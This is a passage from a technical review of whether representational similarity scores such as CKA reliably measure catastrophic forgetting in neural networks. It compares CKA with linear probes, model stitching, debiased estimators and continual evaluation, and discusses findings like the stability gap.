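| ResNet | 2 | 0.88 | 71.62% | 71.34% | −0.28 |
| ResNet | 3 | 0.78 | 77.64% | 76.52% | −1.12 |
| ResNet | 4 | 0.31 | 80.06% | 78.98% | −1.08 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.22 | 85.82% | 80.10% | −5.72 |
| VGG | 0 | 0.95 | 67.94% | 66.86% | −1.08 |
| VGG | 1 | 0.93 | 73.60% | 72.52% | −1.08 |
| VGG | 2 | 0.85 | 78.58% | 75.68% | −2.90 |
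| VGG | 3 | 0.66 | 81.54% | 75.48% | −6.06 |

The ResNet's last block is the example from the first section, where the probe lost far less accuracy than the network. The other rows are even stronger evidence against CKA as a measure of loss. Block 4 of the ResNet and block 0 of the VGG both lost 1.08 points, but their CKAs were 0.31 and 0.95. Block 3 of the VGG lost more than any block of the ResNet, although its CKA of 0.66 is three times that of the ResNet's last block. No single CKA threshold could separate the damaged blocks from the intact ones.

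Within each network, though, blocks with lower CKA scores generally lost more, and the only exceptions are differences of less than 0.2 points. A CKA profile therefore seems a reasonable guide to which layers to examine first, but a poor guide to how much they have lost.

No row in the table compares the two measures on the same trained network. The accuracies have no error bars, and with 5,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point for each, so changes of one point could easily be noise. Davari and colleagues write that CKA fell to 0.2 in both networks, but the lowest VGG score in the table is 0.66. The VGG of Ramasesh and colleagues has five stages and the table lists four, so the 0.2 score may belong to the missing stage.

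I don't think the probe results contradict the claim that the upper layers are responsible for forgetting, and they can even strengthen it. Before training on the second task, probe accuracy on the first task rose by 5.76 points between the ResNet's last two blocks. Afterwards it rose by only 1.12 points, so the last block had lost about four-fifths of the accuracy it added. Block 3 of the VGG added 2.96 points before the second task and nothing afterwards.

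Ramasesh and colleagues had run a similar test themselves, fitting a linear classifier after the second task to activations from throughout the network. The ResNet's first-task accuracy had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the new classifier reached 75.9%. The VGG's had fallen from 79.7% to 58.8%, and the classifier reached 79.0%. The DenseNet's had fallen from 86.9% to 47.5%, and the classifier reached 80.2%. After forgetting, the classifier relied less on the final layers and more on earlier ones. Most of the information had survived somewhere in the network, even where the last layers no longer represented it well.

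The difference between observed and probe accuracy grows over longer sequences. Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a ResNet on them in order. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a linear probe on the final network still reached 64.8%. Replay with 20 stored images per class gave 61.3% observed accuracy and 76.0% probe accuracy, so it beat plain training by about 40 points in observed accuracy and 11 in probe accuracy.

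The measure used can also change the conclusion about network size. Ramasesh and colleagues found that widening a network hardly affected forgetting. In the ten-task experiment, making the ResNet four times as wide raised its final observed accuracy on the first task by only 0.4 points, but its probe accuracy by 5.7 points.

### How much of the new learning survives

In their reply, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that such probe results make representations look more robust than they are. A probe can do fairly well on a task that the network has not yet trained on, because earlier tasks have taught it useful features. They therefore divide the accuracy lost after a task by the accuracy gained while learning it:

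relative forgetting = (*r*_*j,j* − *r*_*j+n,j*) / (*r*_*j,j* − *r*_*j−1,j*),

where *r*_*i,j* is accuracy on task *j* after training on tasks 1 to *i*.

Suppose probe accuracy on some task is 75% before the network trains on it, 88% just afterwards and 76% a few tasks later. The probe has lost 12 points, which is 92% of the 13 it gained. If the network's own accuracy goes from 20% to 88% and back to 24%, it has lost 64 points, or 94% of its gain. Both have lost almost the same share of their gains, although the network has lost more than five times as many points.

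Hess and colleagues found this pattern in networks that learned 19 five-class tasks from MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs. For all but the first few tasks, the representation lost nearly everything it had gained from a task, as the output did.

To explain the exception, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after that task, probe accuracy was 12 to 23 points higher for the network that had trained on it, depending on the task. By the end of the sequence, the gap had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. Most of what the first network appeared to remember was information it could also have learned from other tasks.

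This matters for the split CIFAR-10 results because they concern a first task, and Hess and colleagues also find that representations of first tasks hold up well. The linear classifiers of Ramasesh and colleagues allow a rough check. On an untrained ResNet, such a classifier reached 42.0% accuracy. The trained ResNet lost about 3% of its gain over that baseline in the representation, compared with 31% of its gain over a 20% baseline at the output. The loss in the representation is therefore small, but it may not be small for tasks that come later in a sequence.

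Hess and colleagues also asked whether forgetting features does harm beyond the old task. They saved a copy of the network after every task, joined the copies' representations and fitted a probe to the result. This ensemble learns exactly as the ordinary network does but can't forget. On a twentieth task that neither had trained on, the ensemble's probe accuracy improved by 27.4% after the first task, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network. The joined representation has many more dimensions, which could help a probe, but Hess and colleagues reached the same conclusion after reducing the number of dimensions.

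The two groups are answering different questions. Absolute probe accuracy indicates how well the network could perform the old task now with a retrained readout, which is what an engineer needs to know to recover the old performance. To explain what the network lost, we need relative forgetting, which indicates how much of what the network learned from that task remains. High probe accuracy alone doesn't show this.

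### Similarity up to a linear map

If probes are the standard, a similarity score should ignore any change that a new linear readout could undo. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, propose such a measure, which they call representation discrepancy. It applies the best linear map *T* to the later representation and takes the largest remaining distance for any input:

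*D* = min_*T* max_*x* ‖*h*_old(*x*) − *T h*_new(*x*)‖.

When *D* is small, any linear classifier that worked on the old representation has a counterpart that works about equally well on the new one. *D* can also be large when such a counterpart exists, because the part of the old representation that no linear map can recover may be irrelevant to the task.

The four-input example from the previous section shows both properties. Swapping or rescaling the units gives a discrepancy of zero, as it should. Deleting the weak unit, which the old task needs, gives 1, while deleting the strong unit, which the task doesn't need, gives 3. The measure fixes CKA's problem with rescaling, but it still gives the more harmful deletion the lower discrepancy because it doesn't use the labels.

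In practice, discrepancy followed probe accuracy fairly closely. Kim and colleagues trained ResNets on sequences of 50 tasks and found a roughly linear relationship between discrepancy and the fall in probe accuracy, with an *R*² of 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on low-resolution ImageNet photographs.

They also derive an upper bound on the discrepancy. The bound grows as the network learns more tasks and then levels off at a value proportional to the size of the layer's largest activation. Deeper layers had larger activations in their experiments, so the bound permits more forgetting there. Their theory also suggests that deeper layers reach the plateau sooner and wider networks reach it later.

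An upper bound only limits how large the discrepancy can be, and part of the derivation assumes that activations drift at a steady rate, which nobody has fully proved. The experiments are therefore better evidence. Probe accuracy on the first task fell over about the first ten later tasks and then stayed within a band. Deeper blocks lost more accuracy and levelled off sooner, which agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues that forgetting is concentrated in the deeper layers. The link between forgetting and activation size is less certain, because both increased with depth across the nine blocks and something else about depth could explain both.

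### Replay separates the readout from the representation

Lanzillotta and colleagues gave stronger evidence that readout and representation fail separately by showing that replay affects one much more than the other. They varied the number of stored examples and measured both observed accuracy and probe accuracy, using ResNets and vision transformers on three image datasets. Small buffers kept old classes linearly separable, but the network needed far larger ones to classify them accurately. The gap between probe accuracy and observed accuracy closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data.

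This complicates the earlier finding that replay works by stabilizing the upper layers. A small replay buffer can preserve most of the information a linear probe uses, even though the network still gives wrong answers.

Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the gap with neural collapse, in which, late in training, the activations of all the training images in a class shrink towards a single point. The few stored images of an old class collapse especially tightly. Many boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, and nothing in training favours the one that also separates the rest of the class, whose activations remain more spread out.

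They tested this with linear discriminant analysis, which builds a classifier from each class's average and spread. With the true averages and spreads, it classified old images well. Accuracy dropped when they substituted estimates from the stored images, and with both estimated, it fell below the network's own accuracy. The representation contained the information needed to classify old images, but the stored images gave misleading estimates of where the boundaries should go.

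Their theory gives a different account of what happens to old classes without replay. Late in training, the new task changes activations only within the directions that separate its own classes. What remains of an old class lies outside those directions. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, multiplies that remainder by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is now the strength of the decay. With their CIFAR-100 settings of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the remainder would take about 69,000 steps to halve. Any amount of replay prevents the separation between old classes from vanishing entirely.

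The theory describes networks that have trained for a long time. Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the early stages of training on a new task, when forgetting probably begins. The buffer-size experiments don't depend on this theory, and they are the clearest evidence here that readout failure is a separate problem.

### What a probe cannot show

Fitting a probe takes labelled data from the old task, which the network no longer has, although a small amount may be enough. Davari and colleagues classified each image by the nearest class average, computed from five stored images per class, and reached 48.0% on the first of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary network. They had also trained the higher-scoring network with a different loss, one that draws images of the same class together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new readout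 alone.

A high probe score also doesn't prove that the network remembered anything. In one version of the ten-task experiment, Davari and colleagues trained in an online setting, with far less learning per task. The ResNet scored only 18.6% on the first task immediately after learning it, but a probe at the end of the sequence reached 39.8%. Retention can't explain that increase. Later tasks may have improved the network's features, and the probe itself was trained on the first task's data.

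Results from untrained networks support the same point. Ramasesh and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the activations of a randomly initialized VGG reached 54.3%, not far below the 58.8% for the trained VGG after forgetting. They included this control because a network has many more activations than an image has pixels, and the extra dimensions alone can make classes easier to separate.

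A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The probe might rely on a direction that the old head always ignored. Resets are better here because they test whether the network's own later layers can use what the earlier layers supply. Combining the two methods would be more informative than using either alone. If a layer has high probe accuracy but the old upper layers can't use its output, the format of its representation has probably changed. Low accuracy on both tests suggests a loss of linearly readable information.

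### The same inference in recent work

Researchers still use similarity to an earlier checkpoint as evidence about forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training a language model further: supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate supplied answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers it generates itself. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks.

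Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and measured how similar their representations were to the original model's, using a version of CKA that considers only near neighbours. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the shift in representations appears as catastrophic forgetting.

The scores support the claim that reinforcement learning changed the model's general representation of text less than the other training method did. They don't show that this change caused the forgetting, because the two methods differ in many ways and the paragraphs used to compute the scores have no particular connection to the abilities that declined.

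In another experiment in the same paper, Shenfeld and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much they forgot about classifying clothing. The size of the change in activations predicted forgetting with an *R*² of only 0.52 to 0.55, and the relationship differed between training methods, which is a reason for caution in inferring forgetting from such changes. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the original and retrained networks on the new task, which measures how much the probabilities they assign to answers differ. Its *R*² was 0.96 in this experiment and 0.71 in the language models.

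Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on this quantity by constructing training labels that were fully correct but kept the network's outputs as close as possible to the original ones. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is much better evidence than the similarity scores, but it concerns outputs, and they say they still have no mechanistic account of why larger shifts disrupt old knowledge.

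*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) examines machine unlearning, a deliberate attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. Low similarity to the original model would show only that unlearning had changed something. For a better comparison, Yong and colleagues trained ten new networks from scratch without the unwanted class and tested whether the unlearned models resembled them.

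The table shows some of their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The similarity scores use images of the removed class. The last column shows how many epochs of training on five such images a model needed to again recognize at least 90% of that class, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy on removed class | CKA with retrained networks | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
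| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10) |
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | – |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | not reached (0 of 3) |

The retrained networks scored only about 0.80 against one another, so even ideal forgetting would not produce a CKA of 1. Yong and colleagues used the variation among these networks to set a range of 0.777 to 0.836 and treated scores outside it as evidence of a difference from retraining. They did not treat scores inside the range as proof that a model had forgotten. SSD seems successful judging by its outputs, but its score of 0.603 against the retrained networks is barely higher than the original model's.

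Similar baselines would help in studying ordinary forgetting. For the split CIFAR-10 experiment, one could compare the network trained on the second task with a copy that kept training on the first. This would show how much of the fall to 0.22 comes from continued training and how much from the change of task.

Even with a good baseline, CKA does not measure how much information remains. POUR-D was the closest of these four unlearned models to the retrained networks, yet it relearned the forgotten class in about a third of the time they needed. Amnesiac was by far the furthest from the retrained networks and never relearned the class. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but by then its accuracy on all the other classes had fallen to zero.

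## When the score depends on dominant directions, outliers or the chosen inputs

CKA and linear probes often disagreed about how much a layer had lost. Researchers have since identified several reasons, mostly by deliberately altering a representation and checking whether the score changes.

### Dominant directions

CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, which is why it was still 0.994 after the four-input example lost its weak unit. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for the same effect in BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units. They split the last layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. They then deleted these components group by group, starting with the weakest, and tracked how well a linear probe could tell positive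 from negative sentences in film reviews.

For each measure, they counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the representation more, by that measure, than two BERT models trained from different random seeds typically differed. The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
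| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the deletions, the probe had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance.

The arithmetic is simple when one representation is a copy of the other with some components missing. If λᵢ is the variance along component *i*, then

CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all components).

Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting all the weak directions removes half of the total variance but leaves CKA at 0.995. Procrustes responds more strongly to the same deletion, giving a squared distance of 0.59. This distance ranges from 0 to 2 because Ding and colleagues first scale both representations to the same overall size. They explain that Procrustes compares the spread along each direction, whereas CKA multiplies squared spreads, so the largest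 directions dominate its score.

PWCCA detected the deletions earliest but did badly on the opposite test, in which a measure should treat the same layer of two differently seeded networks as similar. Across five pairs of BERT models, the PWCCA distance between the two networks' seventh layers was larger than the distance from the seventh layer to any other layer of its own network. CKA did best, with the seventh layer closer to the other network's seventh than to its own network's fourth or tenth. With Procrustes, this held only for layers at least four or five away.

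Ding and colleagues then combined both requirements in one number. They took the most accurate representation in a collection as the reference. For every other representation, they measured its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, then computed the rank correlation between the two. Some of their results for language models follow.

| What varied | Measure of function | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
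|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs whose shared words mislead | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.243 |

Procrustes was the best measure only in the last row, where every measure did poorly, but it was close to the best in the other rows. CKA was best when the differences were between layers and worst when they were in weak components.

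It isn't clear which row is closest to catastrophic forgetting. These deletions removed the weakest directions first by design, but training on a new task won't necessarily erode those first. The threshold may also be too lenient for checkpoints, because two checkpoints of one network may resemble each other more than two networks with different seeds do. CKA might detect smaller losses with a threshold taken from continued training on the old task.

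### Outliers and shifted groups

Two of the researchers behind the probe study of split CIFAR-10 also examined the reverse problem, in which CKA collapses although the task is as easy as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are and move all the others the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

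ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖*m*‖² / *E*‖*x*‖² × √*R*.

Here *m* is the average activation of the inputs that stayed, *E*‖*x*‖² is the average squared length of all the activations, and *R* = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² estimates how many directions carry a substantial share of the variance. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula. After a large enough move, the similarity matrix mostly shows which inputs moved, and CKA depends on how well the division between moved and unmoved inputs fits the original arrangement.

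A single outlier can be enough to bring CKA close to zero. Because CKA subtracts the column means, moving one input away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/*n*. With 10,000 inputs, an *R* of 100 and an outlier that started at an average distance from the centre, the limit of CKA is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have kept their arrangement exactly.

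Davari and colleagues tested CKA on the representations of 10,000 training images in the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 classifier. They fitted linear boundaries between the classes, then moved the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier labelled over 90% of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but they had to move it much further.

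They then trained a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that had 85.9% accuracy and continued training it with two objectives. One kept its outputs close to the original network's, and the other pushed the CKA scores between its eight layers towards a target. The balance between the two objectives adjusted automatically to protect accuracy. Accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers as similar as possible and 85.4% after they made them as dissimilar as possible. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%.

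In the network whose layers had been made similar, training had pushed some images of one class far away from all the other images. The theorem describes this kind of shift, though nobody had specified that training should produce it.

These scores compare layers within one network, and the researchers were deliberately trying to change the scores. The experiment shows that CKA can change without a matching change in behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such shifts. But they cite at least one natural case, in which Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that a few dominant images had caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks.

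### Lost function at high similarity

High scores can be misleading too, especially near the input. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters looked completely different and weren't equally useful when tested with probes. The 0.97 score in the first block of the two-task ResNet is therefore weaker evidence of preserved learning than it seems.

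Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's activations. Like Almudévar and Ortega's experiment, it joins the front layers of one network to the back layers of another through a small fitted layer. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, write the combined network as

*h*(*x*) = *g*_back(*T*(*f*_front(*x*))).

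Both networks stay frozen, and only *T*, a linear map plus an offset, is trained. The similarity score is the accuracy of the combined network.

The fitted layer can make this test too easy to pass. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues, who in 2025 reported successfully stitching together networks that relied on different visual cues. As a stricter test, Athanasiadis and colleagues fit *T* on artificial images, optimized from random noise until the front network represents them almost exactly as it does real photographs. They then test the combined network on real photographs. If the back network depends on cues that the front network doesn't use, this stricter test should reveal the difference.

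In *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb and Beyerer (2022) studied forgetting with a version of stitching that has no fitted layer. They fed the new checkpoint's activations directly into the later layers of the old one. Ramasesh and colleagues had performed the same operation by resetting the upper layers, but Kalb and Beyerer repeated it at every layer.

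Their network, ERFNet, assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Its encoder extracts features and its decoder turns them into a labelled image. The network learned 15 kinds of object and then five more. In the main version of the second task, the old objects still appeared in the photographs but were labelled "background". The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes.

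The first five layers barely changed. In the deeper encoder layers, the joined network kept only about 30% of its original score after plain training, but about 90% after training with EWC or with MAS, another method that penalises changes to important weights. In the decoder, however, a network trained with MAS and joined just before the third layer still recognised old objects such as people, but one joined a layer later labelled them as background.

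For EWC and MAS, CKA showed much less change in the decoder than stitching did. Kalb and Beyerer conclude that small changes in the activations severely affected what the network could do. They also addressed the cause by using a loss function that allows for old objects being labelled as background. With this loss, the sudden change at that layer disappeared for MAS, and its score on the first task's classes rose from 30.6% to 45.8%.

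This is good evidence that CKA can be high despite a functional failure, but it doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. Without a fitted layer, the joined network would fail if the units had merely changed places, which CKA ignores by design, or if a weak but important direction had vanished. Repeating the stitch with a fitted layer would help separate these cases. The comparison with CKA also covers only one small network and one split of the classes.

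### Few inputs and many units

Unrelated representations can have a high CKA when there are few inputs and many units. This happens because the diagonal entries of both similarity matrices compare each input with itself, so they are large whatever the network has learned. In random data, the other entries shrink relative to the diagonal as the number of units grows, so both matrices come to resemble the identity matrix and therefore each other.

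*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the score of two independent random matrices. When both have *p* units and *n* inputs, the formula reduces to *p*/(*p* + *n* + 1).

| Inputs | Units | Approximate CKA of unrelated random data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 | 0.05 |
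| 1,000 | 512 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 |

Real activations vary along fewer directions than random data do, so their chance level is usually lower than this, but the problem still arises in practice. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA hardly changed. A debiased version, which discards the diagonal and adjusts for its removal, correctly fell to zero. Debiased scores can be slightly negative.

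Debiasing doesn't remove every error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the denominator remains biased if the recorded units are only a sample of a larger population. This matters more for brains than for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of CKA or the squared Procrustes distance can be unbiased.

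Xiong and colleagues study a measure related to CKA that, unlike CKA, has an unbiased estimator. It is the squared distance between the two similarity structures. It doesn't divide by their sizes as CKA does, so it changes when activations grow or shrink. The estimator's error falls roughly as 1/*n* + 1/*p*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *p* the number of units, so adding inputs eventually stops helping if there are few units. They present it as a measure whose errors they can calculate, not as a better measure than CKA.

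The bias raises similarity scores, so in studies of forgetting it can inflate a high score but can't explain a low one such as 0.22. In convolutional networks, early layers often have the most activations because they keep the image at a higher resolution. If each activation counts as a unit, the bias is greatest in these early layers, where researchers report the most stability, and using too few images would exaggerate their contrast with later layers.

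*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a correction that works for any similarity measure. The correction shuffles the inputs of one representation many times, takes a high percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, and rescales the real score so that perfect similarity stays at 1. Anyone who searches many pairs of layers for the best match must repeat the search on each shuffle, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

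The correction changed a prominent result about whether vision and language models become more alike as they improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that, across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for a nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Scoring higher than shuffled inputs shows only that two models are related, which is already known for two checkpoints of one network, so comparing checkpoints also needs a stricter standard.

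### Old-task and new-task inputs

A similarity score compares two networks on one set of inputs, and it can change with the inputs chosen. Suppose that two old-task images have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in a layer with two units, and that two new-task images have the same activations. Training then raises unit 2 by 4 for both old images and changes nothing else. CKA is 0.24 on all four images, but 1 on either pair alone. The old pair scores 1 because CKA subtracts the mean activation, which removes the shift that both images share, and the new pair scores 1 because its activations did not change.

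The harm depends on the readout. An old head that uses only unit 1 would be unaffected, but a shared head that predicts a new class when unit 2 is high would misclassify both old images, even though CKA on the old task's inputs is 1.

Something similar may well happen in practice. Palit and colleagues traced the early collapse in their transformer to a shift shared by the representations of the old facts. CKA on the old facts alone would remove that shift before comparing the representations, so it would probably fail to detect the main cause of the collapse. Adding new-task inputs could reveal the shift, but the score would then also reflect what the network had learned about the new task.

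In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested how much similarity scores between 64 trained vision models depend on the choice of images. They computed linear CKA between every pair of models on each of 23 datasets, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The rankings of pairs carried over fairly well, but the scores often changed, and those of pairs with middling similarity varied the most.

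Consistency across datasets depended on the training method. Comparisons among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, were the most consistent, and comparisons between ordinary classifiers and models trained on images with captions were the least.

Ciernik and colleagues also found that the link between similarity and performance depended on the images. Models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, but the link was weak on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, where many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. The study compared separately trained models, so its figures don't give the size of the effect for two checkpoints of one model. But the old and new tasks in a forgetting experiment use different datasets, so a similarity score measured on one can't replace a score measured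 on the other.

### Which measure to trust

No measure avoids all of these problems. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test so far, benchmarks 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of networks designed to differ, for instance by training some on random labels. The last checks whether layers further apart within a network get lower similarity scores.

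Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a nearest-neighbour score that researchers seldom use, ranked first for vision. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Two versions of Procrustes gave clearly different results, although they differ only in whether they first equalize the overall size of the representations. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which ran new measures on the same benchmark, also describes performance as very task-dependent.

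The accuracy test is probably the most relevant to forgetting, and its results were weak. Klabunde and colleagues give detailed figures for one network in each domain. In those figures, the best correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.42, and CKA's correlations were 0.27 for graphs, −0.06 for language and 0.36 for vision. The networks differed only in their random seeds, so their accuracies probably differed little, and a large loss after a second task should be easier to detect. The test also uses only the last hidden layer, so it can't show which measure is best for finding the layer where forgetting occurs.

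Choosing a measure by its overall rank therefore makes little sense. For checking whether an old readout still works, a direct join or a reset is better than any of the 24 measures.

### What to report

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and interpreting each result according to the kind of similarity it captures. For a study of forgetting, CKA, Procrustes and a nearest-neighbour score are a reasonable minimum, because they respond differently to weak directions and to shifted groups. If CKA falls sharply while neighbours stay the same, a few outliers or a shift of one class may be responsible. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs would test for the effect of outliers, and computing it within each class would test for a class shift.

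Studies should report debiased CKA, along with the numbers of inputs and units. They should give separate scores for old-task and new-task inputs as well as a combined score. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty of their own distance with the bootstrap, which recalculates the distance on many random resamples of the inputs and units. They add that the bootstrap is unreliable when the two representations are nearly identical. Early layers at neighbouring checkpoints may be that similar.

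Resampling doesn't measure how much the result depends on one particular training run. Measuring that requires repeating the whole sequence of tasks from several seeds. The variation between runs can be large. The models behind the third row of Ding and colleagues' table began from the same pretrained network and performed alike on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracies on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from zero to nearly 60%.

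## What two checkpoints cannot show and what measuring at many adds

Even with a perfect similarity measure, comparing two checkpoints would leave out everything that happened between them. It also wouldn't show how much the network would have changed if it had kept training on the old task.

### Different paths to the same loss

Suppose a network's accuracy on an old task is 90% when it starts training on a new task and 60% after 1,000 steps. The table shows three invented paths that accuracy could take between these values.

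| Steps on the new task | 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decay | 90% | 89.7% | 87% | 75% | 60% |
| Crash and partial recovery | 90% | 20% | 35% | 55% | 60% |
| Late collapse | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 60% |

The paths have the same endpoints but different likely explanations. Steady decay suggests that each step does a little damage. A crash within ten steps is too fast to be gradual erosion, and the recovery suggests that much of the old knowledge was hidden or easy to relearn. Palit and colleagues saw a crash and recovery like this in their transformer. A late collapse suggests that something changed near the end, such as the learning rate or the data.

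The remedies differ too. Smaller updates at the start of training might prevent the early crash, and stopping sooner would avoid the late collapse, but neither would do much to prevent steady decay.

### The stability gap

Until recently, most studies of continual learning tested a network only when it finished a task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested replay-trained networks after every training step, using 1,000 images from each task seen so far.

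The table gives the lowest accuracy each old task reached at any time after the network had learned it, averaged over old tasks and five seeds. The first three columns are class-incremental, and Mini-DomainNet is domain-incremental, with the same objects shown as clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

| Steps between tests | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split MiniImageNet | Mini-DomainNet |
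|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 15.8% |

Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply just after each switch to a new task and then partly recovered. De Lange and colleagues call this the stability gap. On Split MiniImageNet, the network finished its 20 tasks with an average accuracy of 32.9%, although accuracy on the typical old task had dropped to almost zero at some point. On Split CIFAR-10, testing every 100 steps missed one task's drop to zero in two of the five runs.

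The final accuracies also understated how much the size of the task change mattered. In another experiment, each new task rotated the handwritten digits further. Increasing the rotation from 10° to 80° per task lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points but lowered the worst accuracy on old tasks by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient, the direction of each training step, into two parts:

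∇*L* = α ∇*L*_new + (1 − α) ∇*L*_old.

When the new task begins, the network has already fitted the stored old examples, so ∇*L*_old is close to zero and the new task's gradient almost entirely determines the first steps. These steps raise the loss on the old examples, which makes ∇*L*_old larger, and the network then relearns them. On this account, replay preserves performance on old tasks partly by restoring it after it has dropped.

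The same reasoning applies to elastic weight consolidation. The gradient of its penalty for weight *i* is λ*F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*), which is zero at the first step because no weight has moved yet. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with elastic weight consolidation too, even when each task had its own head. Their account fits gradient episodic memory less well, because that method adjusts each step to avoid raising the loss on stored examples, yet its gap was larger than that of ordinary replay.

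Accuracy can drop temporarily even when the task stays the same. Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, divided the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves with the same ten classes. They trained a ResNet on one half, then continued training on both halves together. Test accuracy dropped from 89% to 74% and took roughly 3,500 to 4,500 steps to return reliably to its old level. On CIFAR-100, it dropped from 65% to 38%.

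They also averaged the weights of the starting and final networks in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the two checkpoints. The loss stayed low all along this line. Training may have taken another route, though, so a smooth path between two checkpoints doesn't show that training was smooth.

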